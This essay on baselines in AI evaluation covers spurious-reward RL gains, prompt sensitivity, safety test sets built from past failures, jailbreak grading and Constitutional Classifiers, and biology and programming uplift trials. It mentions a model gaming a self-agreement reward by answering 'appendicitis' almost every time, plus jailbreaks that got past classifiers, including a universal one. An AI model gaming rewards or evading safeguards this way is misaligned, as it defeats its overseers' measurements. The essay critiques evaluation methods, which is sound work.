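Much of the dispute over ability concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. In 2025 several groups reported that this training worked surprisingly well with very little information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared rewarding a model for correct answers, for wrong answers, for putting any answer in a box, and at random. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained on a single problem. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) and *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used no correct answers and rewarded the model for being confident.

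All four are among the seven papers that Chandak and colleagues criticised. Chandak and colleagues took some of their fairer baselines from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which tested many models with the same software and with settings suited to each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, for small models in the Qwen2.5 family.

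| Reward | Model | Before, as reported | Before, Hochlehnert and colleagues' settings | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.5 |
| Wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 73.5 |
| Random | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 |
| Any boxed answer | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 63.2 |
| Correct answers, one problem | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 |
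| Confidence (*Maximizing Confidence*) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2 | 64.3 or 82.9 | 82.7 |
| Confidence (Zhao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 | 3.3 | 53.0 |

With the higher baseline, the gain from correct rewards falls from 29.1 points to 14.2, and the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 to 6.5. The model rewarded for boxing its answers ends 1.1 points below that baseline. *Spurious Rewards*, a commentary from the research group at the chip company Graphcore, did the same subtraction on an earlier version of the results and also concluded that some of the gain remained.

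There are two figures for *Maximizing Confidence* because it is unclear which model the researchers started from. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned one has also been trained to follow requests. The paper describes all its models as instruction-tuned. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 82.9% for that version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which would leave no gain. But the paper's reported starting score of 65.2% is close to the 64.3% they measured for the base version. If the researchers started from the base version, the baseline was fair and the gain was about 17 points.

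Zhao and colleagues' small base model did even worse under Hochlehnert and colleagues' settings than in the original paper. A standard evaluation can be unfair to a base model, which may need more help than the standard prompt gives to show what it can do. The instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 57.5%. Zhao and colleagues write that their base model originally produced repetitive text. Qwen2.5-3B, a larger model without this problem, gained only 6.8 points, from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 44 points for the smaller model.

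Chandak and colleagues also compared some trained models with scores that Qwen's developers had obtained by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. They concede that this isn't fully fair when the trained model was tested without examples. But they argue that adding examples requires no training, so a training method that is claimed to improve reasoning should at least produce better scores than examples do.

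Some of the papers' conclusions don't depend on the starting score. Wang and colleagues reached 73.6% both with one problem and with 1,209, and a low baseline doesn't affect that comparison. Zhao and colleagues' small model reached 53.0% with the confidence reward and 56.0% with correct answers. But because the baselines were low, it is uncertain how much either kind of training taught the model.

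### How a prompt hides ability

*Position* (2025), a paper on testing base models for reasoning, describes a model that gave a wrong option and then explained, as a teacher might, why that option was wrong. A grader that reads only the option marks the response as a failure. The paper argues more broadly that a base model produces plausible text, and a wrong answer can be a plausible continuation.

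Much of a model's measured gain can come from learning the answer format alone. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the grader used in *Maximizing Confidence* required the answer to follow four hash signs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0% before training and 64.5% afterwards. Training that rewarded only the correct format raised its score to 28.0%. Wang and colleagues likewise attribute much of their improvement to fixing the format, both when training on some single problems and when training on the full set, although training on certain problems brought further gains.

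Sampling settings also affect scores. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1 for nine models, accuracy changed by up to 15 percentage points. Using the same temperature and length limit before and after training can still favour the trained model if it has learned to work within those settings and the untrained model has not.

Shao and colleagues tested how much the prompt affected their own baseline. They gave the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B five different prompts, one of which was *lorem ipsum*, a meaningless placeholder text.

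| Prompt | Correct | Readable answers | Correct among readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% | 63% |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8% | 72.1% | 77% |
| From the SimpleRL-Zoo project | 63.2% | 85.4% | 74% |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues' | 61.6% | 93.1% | 66% |
| Placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% | 82% |

The last column divides the first by the second, assuming that unreadable answers never scored. Under the default prompt, the model lost points for unreadable answers and also solved a smaller share of the problems it answered readably. Better answer extraction alone would therefore not have given a fair baseline. The Spurious Rewards team's follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, acknowledges that this sensitivity to prompts leads different papers to report different baselines for the same model.

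With the placeholder text, the untrained model scored 68.8%, within 2 points of the model trained on random rewards, but that score isn't necessarily the right baseline. Shao and colleagues found that randomly picked text does not always help, and anyone who tries many prompts on the test questions and keeps the best score will overstate the model's ability. A fair comparison would require choosing the prompt on other questions and putting the same effort into choosing one for the trained model.

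### Whether the trained model would gain as well

Replacing the baseline score of 49.4 with 64.3 while leaving the trained score unchanged may understate the gain from training. Better settings might add 15 points to both models' scores, in which case the reported gain was right. Chandak and colleagues could not rule this out from published figures, and asked researchers to release their trained models and individual test responses so that others could check.

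Shao and colleagues' own experiments answer much of the objection. They repeated the training with each prompt and tested each model with the prompt it was trained on. Models trained with Qwen's default, the "Math Problem:" prompt and the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt ended at similar levels, although their starting scores ranged from 49.4% to 63.2%. So a better prompt mostly raised the baseline, and the gain shrank by roughly the same amount. Shao and colleagues suggest that prompting brings out some of the same behaviour as training, and that training can bring out more.

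One such behaviour is writing a solution as Python code without being able to run it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. After training on any of the spurious rewards, it wrote code in about 90% or more of its answers. Adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python" to the prompt raised accuracy by 15.0 points with no training.

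The shift to code cannot explain the whole gain from random rewards. If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, a model that always wrote code would have scored 60.9%, which is 11.5 points above the baseline, but the reported gain was 21.4 points. The rest must have come from greater accuracy in at least one of the two kinds of answer. Shao and colleagues found that discouraging repetitive text also raised accuracy.

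Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to a limit in the training algorithm, which holds back updates that would change the probability of a piece of text by more than 20%. A piece with a probability of 0.02 hits the upper limit at 0.024, but one with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible. Habits that are already common therefore tend to become more common, even if the rewards carry no information. Without the limit, random rewards brought no meaningful improvement on average, though a few runs still did well. In their revised abstract of February 2026, Shao and colleagues wrote that random rewards can produce large gains "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

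### Small tests and lucky runs

A baseline can also come out low by chance. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40, so a single problem moves the score by 3.3 or 2.5 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Running one model on a different computer cluster changed its AIME score by up to 8 points.

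Both scores in a before-and-after comparison have this noise. Suppose each score has a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between them has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so training that has no effect will appear to raise the score by 7 points or more about one time in six. A team that tries six ineffective methods and publishes the best result has a good chance of reporting a gain that large. Averaging ten runs of each model, as Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend, reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 2 points.

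OpenRS, a method for further training a small reasoning model, was originally reported to raise scores by 10 to 15 points. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran AIME 2024, the starting model scored 28.7% and three versions of OpenRS scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. None of these differences was statistically significant. Of the reinforcement-learning methods they tested on that starting model, only DeepScaleR brought robust improvements across benchmarks.

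Averaging repeated runs reduces random error but doesn't correct for a bad prompt. If the prompt leads a model to write its answer in the wrong place, the model will do so in every run, and the average score will be precise but too low.

### Which gains survive

Reinforcement learning on base models still produces gains under better measurement, but they are smaller. With Hochlehnert and colleagues' settings, three methods raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% on MATH-500 to between 76.5% and 79.4%. Shao and colleagues reached 78.5% with correct rewards, which is in the same range. But Qwen's instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. Someone choosing a model would use that version as the baseline and see no gain.

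Another weakness of MATH-500 as a test of Qwen models is that they had probably seen many of its problems before, so training may have helped them recall those problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on faulty rewards, cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B received the first 60% of each problem and reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. To avoid testing recall, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic problems in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. Accurate rewards brought steady improvement on these problems beyond what the base model could do, while random or wrong rewards did not. Correct rewards also had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, a competition held after the release of the models Shao and colleagues used. The other rewards changed scores there by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

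Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, reached a compatible result using a different method. They tested several of the surprising claims, including that one training example is enough, on various models and tasks. Most held only where the base model was already strong at the task, measured by how often at least one of several attempts succeeded. Ordinary training with accurate rewards also worked in the harder cases.

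The cause of the random-reward gains is unresolved. *Checking the Checkers* lists three competing explanations: the update limit, memorised problems and the strength of the starting model. The third comes from work that found the update limit's effect too small to provide a signal and saw gains on some models outside the Qwen family. The studies used different prompts and models, so their results are hard to reconcile.

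Researchers also disagree about whether to compare single attempts or many. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues) found that base models already solve nearly all of MATH-500 and AIME 2024 if they get 1,024 tries at each problem. Training can add almost nothing to that baseline, and the paper concludes that most current methods make existing solutions more likely rather than discovering new ones. The baseline is demanding, since a model with 1,024 tries may also reach a right answer by bad reasoning. A model that is right the first time is still an improvement for a user who gets one answer. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found gains with both one attempt and 32 when reinforcement learning came directly after a model's initial training. When the model first learned from written solutions, reinforcement learning mainly made its existing answers more reliable.

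Even when the baseline is correct, a gain on one benchmark may not be a gain in general reasoning. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained some models on a benchmark's practice questions and others directly on its test questions, and both groups did almost equally well. They also found that trained models with strong scores struggled when the type or difficulty of the questions changed.

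### Giving the untrained model the same practice

If prompts can't make a comparison fair, researchers can train the untrained model a little before testing it. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, do this in two stages, for the base model and for each fine-tuned version of it:

1. The model practises on one problem with a known answer, which teaches it the expected layout.
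2. It practises on the test questions without their answers. Its reward is for agreeing with the answer it gives most often itself.

Published versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an average reported advantage of 27.07 points over the base model, but this almost vanished after both stages. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from solutions written by a much stronger model, was the one version that kept a consistent lead. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that learning from written solutions generalised better than reinforcement learning.

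To check whether models that practise on test questions simply adapt to the test, Wang and Heckel had models practise on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. The scores were very similar. The procedure was also more stable than conventional training on 1,000 solved problems, where the choice of problems changed one model's result by more than 16 points.

The more serious difficulty is that both stages are reinforcement learning. If a base model catches up after this practice, it didn't need expensive training to reach that level, but it may still have needed some training rather than just a good prompt. In the extreme, equal practice gives the baseline the same treatment the experiment was meant to evaluate, so the measured gain falls to zero even if the treatment works. Wang and Heckel's result is better evidence that the models needed little training than that fine-tuning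 achieved nothing.

Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority answer can also fail. On a set of hospital cases, one model that skipped the first stage learned to earn this reward by answering "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses. Majority voting also works poorly in programming, where two correct programs may look quite different.

### Safety tests built from past failures

In a safety comparison, a bad baseline is a high rate of harmful responses. Developers often measure this rate on prompts that earlier models handled badly, which introduces regression to the mean.

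Suppose a model gives a harmful response to any given prompt 20% of the time, at random. A developer tries 1,000 prompts once each, observes 200 failures and makes those 200 prompts the new safety test. The old model's recorded failure rate on this test is 100%, because the test includes only prompts it failed. If the developer runs the same model again, it fails on about 40 of the 200. The failure rate appears to have dropped by 80%, even though the model hasn't changed. A new model that halves the risk would fail on about 20 prompts and appear to have cut it by 90%.

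Real prompts differ in difficulty, which makes the effect smaller. If *p* is the chance of failure on a given prompt, the expected failure rate when the old model retakes the test is

average of *p*² / average of *p*.

When *p* is 0.2 for every prompt, this gives 0.2. When the model always fails on a fifth of the prompts and never on the rest, it gives 1, so there is no false improvement. If half the prompts have a *p* of 0.1 and half 0.3, it gives 0.25. The drop therefore depends on how random the failures are, which we can't measure with one run per prompt.

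Running the old model again on the finished test removes this error, because its new failures played no part in choosing the prompts. This takes little effort if the developer still has the old model, but it corrects only for chance variation in that model's responses. For example, two equally safe models might each always fail on a fifth of all prompts, with the two sets independent of each other. On a test built from the old model's failures, the old model would fail every time, however often it was rerun, while the new one would fail 20% of the time. The test would still show an 80% improvement, even though the new model is no safer.

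In 2021, Phang and colleagues studied this kind of selection in language benchmarks, using 18 models to filter out easy questions. Stronger filtering models produced harder tests. The choice of filter could change how the tested models ranked. In two benchmarks that people had written to defeat a particular model, that model scored disproportionately low. Filtering also left a higher proportion of questions on which human annotators disagreed. A safety test filtered this way could become a collection of borderline cases in which the "harmful" label is doubtful.

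Fresh prompts solve both problems, provided the developer draws them from the same source and does not screen them against either model. But serious failures may be rare, which makes a change in their rate hard to detect. If an old model fails in 0.1% of conversations and a new one in 0.05%, a developer needs roughly 47,000 conversations per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Testing on hard prompts takes far fewer conversations and is a sensible way to find faults for engineers to fix, but it is a poor way to estimate how many faults users will encounter.

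### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesired responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. The company published results from difficult test conversations alongside estimates for ordinary ChatGPT traffic. It had chosen the test conversations because they were likely to draw undesired responses, and explained that it wanted tests on which models would not yet score perfectly. It warned that the error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use.

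| Topic | Acceptable responses on the hard test, previous GPT-5 → update | Implied fall in undesired responses | Estimated fall in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% → 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the AI | 50% → 97% | 94% | 80% |

The hard test shows a larger improvement than ordinary traffic for two of the three topics but a slightly smaller one for suicide and self-harm, so results on hard prompts aren't always inflated. The headline range of 65% to 80% comes from the traffic estimates, which are the better choice.

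The previous model's 27% could reflect the grading criteria as well as the choice of conversations. OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of the behaviour it wanted, used them to improve the model, and then graded both versions by them. The older version may have responded acceptably by some other standard but missed a requirement it had never trained on, much as an untrained model can put a correct answer in the wrong place. When clinicians rated responses to difficult conversations, they found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older model. That comparison used a different baseline and different conversations, so it doesn't show how much the grading contributed, but it does suggest that 89% is a poor summary of how much improvement a person would notice.

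The two OpenAI system cards from 2026 discussed at the start also rely on prompts that target earlier models' failures. If OpenAI reran the older models on the finished tests, chance variation in their original responses no longer affects the comparison, but the prompts still target those models' weaknesses. Adaptive attackers avoid this problem because they look for weaknesses in whichever model they are attacking.

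### Harmful responses that contain no harm

The attack success rate depends on what the grader counts as success. Some graders count any response that isn't a refusal, so an attack counts as successful even if the model agrees to explain how to build a weapon and then produces vague nonsense.

Souly and colleagues built the 2024 benchmark StrongREJECT to deal with jailbreaks that get a model to answer but produce nothing useful. They had tried to reproduce a claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic defeated GPT-4 43% of the time, and got useless instructions back. StrongREJECT's grader gives refusals a zero and scores other responses by how specific and convincing they are. Many existing graders greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, compared with human judgement. One reason is that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training often make the model less competent too.

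Grading that counts any compliance with a harmful request as harm inflates a safety gain when the new training mainly removes responses that comply but give no useful help. Suppose an old model complies with 40 of 100 harmful requests but gives useful help in only 10 cases, while its successor complies with 10 and gives useful help in 8. Harm falls by 75% if all compliance counts, but by only 20% if the help must be useful. Resampling the old model's responses wouldn't fix this, because it would produce the same empty responses again. The remedy is to grade both models' responses for usefulness and have people check a sample of the grades.

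### Comparisons with an unprotected model

A developer can also compare a new safeguard against a model that lacks protections its users already have. Anthropic's 2025 work on Constitutional Classifiers used a reasonable baseline, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its ordinary safety training. The classifiers are separate programs, trained on examples generated from written rules, that block harmful requests and responses. Anthropic tested them with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, including many of the attacks known to work best. The attack success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them.

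That is the right comparison for measuring what the classifiers add to the model, but it may not describe what changes for users. If a service already had a filter that held attacks to 20%, replacing it with one that holds them to 4.4% would cut successful attacks by 78%, not the 95% measured against the bare model. The 86% is also the success rate for a set of strong attacks, not for the requests Claude normally receives.

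The 4.4% level is informative regardless of the baseline, but it too was measured on a fixed set of prompts. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version in February 2025, four participants got through all eight stages, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on many different requests. Constitutional Classifiers++, the January 2026 paper on the successor system, focuses more on levels, reporting a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic and describing over 1,700 hours of attempts by people to break the system. However, its claimed fortyfold reduction in computation is an improvement score, measured against a version of the new design that uses more computation rather than against the 2025 system.

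Publishing the scores before and after fine-tuning lets others replace a bad baseline, though it doesn't correct it. Because Shao and colleagues reported the 49.4% baseline as well as the 29.1-point gain, critics could substitute 64.3% and recalculate the gain. Readers can't do this with only a claim of "80% fewer harmful responses", which could mean a fall from 50% to 10% on prompts written to elicit harmful responses, or from 0.05% to 0.01% in ordinary use.

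## Uplift trials and their control groups

A developer can test a model before and after training without involving any users. To find out how much the model helps people, researchers have to compare those who use it with those who don't. They usually do this in a randomised trial, known as an uplift trial, and calculate

uplift = average result with AI − average result without AI.

The control group's average is the baseline. Random assignment determines only who goes into that group. The researchers still decide which tools its members may use, how long they have and how much they are paid, and each decision can raise or lower the baseline.

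For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials in fields including biosecurity, programming and medicine. The studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. In some, the control group had only basic internet search or other non-AI tools, while in others it had human experts or rival software.

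### One AI group and eight control groups

Suppose each participant writes a plan for a difficult project and examiners mark the plans out of 100. The group with the AI system averages 60. The table gives invented averages for eight possible control groups.

| Control group | Control average | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Usual tools without AI, and the same time, training and pay as the AI group | 45 | 15 |
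| A textbook but no internet | 30 | 30 |
| Usual tools, half the time | 37 | 23 |
| Usual tools, little reason to try hard | 39 | 21 |
| Usual tools, but one in five gives up and scores zero | 40 | 20 |
| Usual tools, but out of practice at working without AI | 40 | 20 |
| Usual tools, with AI answers in ordinary web search | 52 | 8 |
| Usual tools, but one in three secretly uses the AI system | 50 | 10 |

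The AI group does the same work in every row, yet the uplift ranges from 8 to 30 points. The 30-point figure is correct for people who have only a textbook, and misleads only if someone takes it for the AI's advantage over the internet. One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed gave a similar example from programming. Programmers had editors that completed words for them before the coding assistant Copilot existed, so a trial that took these editors away would count the benefits of word completion as Copilot's.

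Motivation is hard to equalise because participants know which group they are in. The AI group may try harder because they expect to succeed, while controls who hoped to use the AI may become discouraged. A drug trial can give its controls a placebo, but there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot. Paying for good results would give the controls a reason to try, but Paskov and colleagues point out that it would also give them a reason to cheat.

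The effect of dropout depends on how researchers count the people who leave. In the table, one in five controls gives up and scores zero, which lowers the control average to 40 and makes the uplift 20 points. If the researchers exclude these people instead, the remaining controls average 50 and the uplift falls to 10. Neither figure matches the 15 points that the trial would have measured if these people had stayed and averaged 25.

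If people in the control group secretly use the AI, they raise the baseline. When a share *c* of the group does this and benefits fully, the measured uplift is (1 − *c*) times the true uplift. For example, if a third of the group cheats, a true uplift of 15 points is measured as 10. One interviewee expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where patients in the control group probably can't get the drug.

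AI answers in web search have the same effect without anyone breaking the rules. Researchers should block them for the control group if they want to measure what AI as a whole adds, but leave them in if they want to measure what a new model adds to the tools people already have. In the second case, the baseline rises as search improves. If the AI group's average goes from 60 to 75 over a year while ordinary search users go from 45 to 65, the uplift falls from 15 to 10, although both groups can do much more than before. One interviewee compared this to the frog that doesn't notice the water heating up.

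### Biology trials

Several developers and research groups have used uplift trials to test whether AI helps people with biology that someone could misuse. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial with 50 experts and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher than students without it. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said it was too small to be conclusive.

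Anthropic has reported uplift trials in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models, since 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reviewed seven AI companies and found such a trial only at Anthropic. According to the review, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days for a written planning task. The controls had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Anthropic says it chose the internet as the comparison because it is the most easily accessible alternative. Later system cards include trials in virology and what Anthropic calls creative biology.

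Groups of this size can detect only large effects. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With nine people per group, a measured uplift of 25 points would have a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 45, while 75 people per group would narrow it to about 19 to 31. One person can also shift the average of a small control group. Suppose nine controls average 45 and the AI group averages 60. If one control who would have scored 45 gives up and scores zero, the control average falls to 40, and the ratio of the AI group's average to the control average rises from 1.33 to 1.5.

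Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with little biology experience on eight sets of computer-based tasks. The controls could search the internet but had to switch off AI answers. Across all tasks, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly 3.4 times as high. The paper describes people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, which mistakes the ratio of odds for a ratio of accuracy.

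The uplift is clear, but the control group may have been weak. Most participants in the written tasks were staff paid hourly, with no reward for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues see the lack of a reward as a protection against cheating, but it also gave the controls little reason to persist with hard questions. On one test of practical virology knowledge, the controls scored 5.1%, while participants with AI scored 27.7%. Each question lists four to ten statements, and participants must pick out every true one. Random guessing succeeds about 6% of the time with four statements and far less often with ten. The controls' low score could reflect questions that the internet doesn't help with, a lack of effort, or both.

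In one set of tasks, the control group was unusually strong because both groups received the scientific paper describing the method they needed. The controls scored 0.58 and the AI users 0.53. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper removed much of the AI's potential benefit, which was help with finding the right source. This evidence is only suggestive, because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. Still, a control group that can't find a key document may do much worse than one that starts with it, and either could be the realistic comparison in practice.

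### A trial in a real laboratory

Answering questions on a screen is different from making an experiment work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a 2025 study, asked volunteers to carry out a laboratory procedure with either the internet alone or the internet and a ChatGPT model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks. Their own study was much larger.

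One trial randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work with the internet alone (76 people) or with the internet and leading AI models (77). It took place between June and August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. The control group could use search engines, scientific databases and YouTube, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. Firewalls on the computers and the network blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results.

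The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five controls (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the controls succeeded. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

This control group was stronger than internet access alone might suggest. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. If the researchers had limited the control group to text, they would probably have measured a larger uplift.

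Dropout is unlikely to explain the result. Of the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions, 12 were controls and 13 were in the AI group, and the main analysis kept all of them in their original groups. Four controls admitted to using AI, but in at most a quarter of sessions. Even if AI had helped them fully in those sessions, this would have reduced the measured uplift by only about 1%.

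### Why a wide interval is not evidence of no uplift

The interval around Hong and colleagues' main result is too wide to show that AI gave novices no help. If five successes among 76 controls is about the normal rate, the interval corresponds to anywhere from about one success with AI to 13. The data are compatible with AI being a serious hindrance, making no difference or more than doubling the success rate.

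So few people succeeded that one person could change the ratio considerably. The ratio would have been 0.99 with four successful controls instead of five, and 0.66 with six.

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and chose the size of the trial to detect that difference. The tasks were much harder than expected. They calculated that a trial of this size would have had a 36% chance of producing a significant result if AI had doubled the odds of success.

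To show that uplift is small, researchers have to decide in advance how large an uplift would matter, then run a trial big enough for the whole interval around their estimate to fall below that value. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, especially when the sponsor would prefer to find none. A company that has to show its model adds little danger could get a non-significant result from a tiny trial, or from a task so hard that almost nobody finishes it. Hong and colleagues did neither on purpose, and they say their trial was too small for the success rates they observed.

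Hong and colleagues got more information from partial progress. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. Using a statistical model that combined all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They conclude that the average benefit was probably modest. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but it uses far more of the data than a count of the nine successes.

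The laboratory trial is compatible with the large uplift that Zhang and colleagues found. Both studies used AI models from 2025, but finding the right answer on a screen requires different skills from keeping cells alive for weeks. Hong and colleagues also warn that newer models, and novices with more practice using them, could do better.

### Productivity trials

In programming, the controls are often experts, so the baseline is much higher. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at the evaluation group METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do anyway, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The same people therefore worked under both conditions,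 and the tasks without AI served as the baseline.

The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Without a control condition, the researchers would have had only these estimates, which were wrong about the direction of the effect.

Earlier trials had found large gains from AI. Becker and colleagues cite one in which programmers using AI finished 56% faster, but its task was to write a basic web server from scratch. AI helps more when the person without it would have to look everything up. In their own trial, AI slowed developers more on tasks they already knew how to do. The 19% slowdown is therefore a result for experts working on familiar code with early-2025 tools, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying it to programmers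 in general.

The controls still had some help from AI because they could use search engines that sometimes rely on it. The researchers found three cases of cheating in 54 screen recordings. Both problems would shrink any measured effect of AI, whether a speedup or a slowdown, but neither is likely to reverse it.

### When people refuse to work without AI

A follow-up study that METR began in August 2025 included 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

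Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 2 hours each with AI and 20 without. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20, a saving of 64%. If the developer withholds the two slow tasks, the remaining eight take 16 hours either way, and the trial shows no benefit. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because the tasks that would have slowed the control group were never in the trial.

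The raw results suggested a speedup. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new recruits 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures probably a lower bound on the real speedup and very weak evidence of its size. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made developers less willing to work without AI.

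| Study | Participants | What the control condition allowed | Effect of AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet, with AI answers blocked | Success rate × 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet, with AI answers switched off | Odds of a correct answer × 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 experienced developers | Usual tools and search engines, but no AI coding tools | Time +19% | +2% to +39% |
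| METR, returning developers | 10 | Work without AI | Time −18% | −38% to +9% |
| METR, new developers | 47 | Work without AI | Time −4% | −15% to +9% |

Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If these were the slowest tasks, leaving them out would again make unaided work look faster than it is. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while waiting, so they couldn't say how long a single task had taken.

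METR is considering several new designs. It could set fixed tasks, which developers cannot withhold, although these would resemble real work less closely. It could assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but that might deter even more of the people who depend on AI. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more of them to work without it.

Companies can avoid the problem by analysing records of ordinary work, where nobody has to give up AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that the software analytics company Faros published in May 2026 on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers' output rose, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster.

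These records cover far more people than any trial, but they lack a randomly assigned control group. If a company compares this year with last year, the difference also reflects changes in staff, projects and management. The choice of outcome matters as well. *Vibe Coding* notes that a count of accepted code changes measures the volume of output rather than productivity, and Becker and colleagues point out that developers can raise the count by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

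### Whether AI use lowers unaided skill

Reluctance to work without AI doesn't prove that people have become worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of such a decline at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction.

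Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical education publisher, gives a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points for this 6-percentage-point fall. After adjustment for factors such as the patient's age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

If AI use caused this fall, it would also exaggerate the uplift in later trials. Suppose the same doctors find adenomas in 30% of examinations when they use AI. The uplift is 7.6 points over their current unaided rate of 22.4%, but only 1.6 points over the earlier rate of 28.4%. Almost four-fifths of the apparent benefit would only make up for skill that the doctors had lost by using AI.

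The right baseline depends on the decision. A hospital that wants to know what would happen if its AI system failed tomorrow should use its doctors' current unaided rate. A hospital deciding whether to introduce AI should use the unaided rate of doctors who haven't yet come to rely on it, because the later loss of skill is one of the harms of introducing it.

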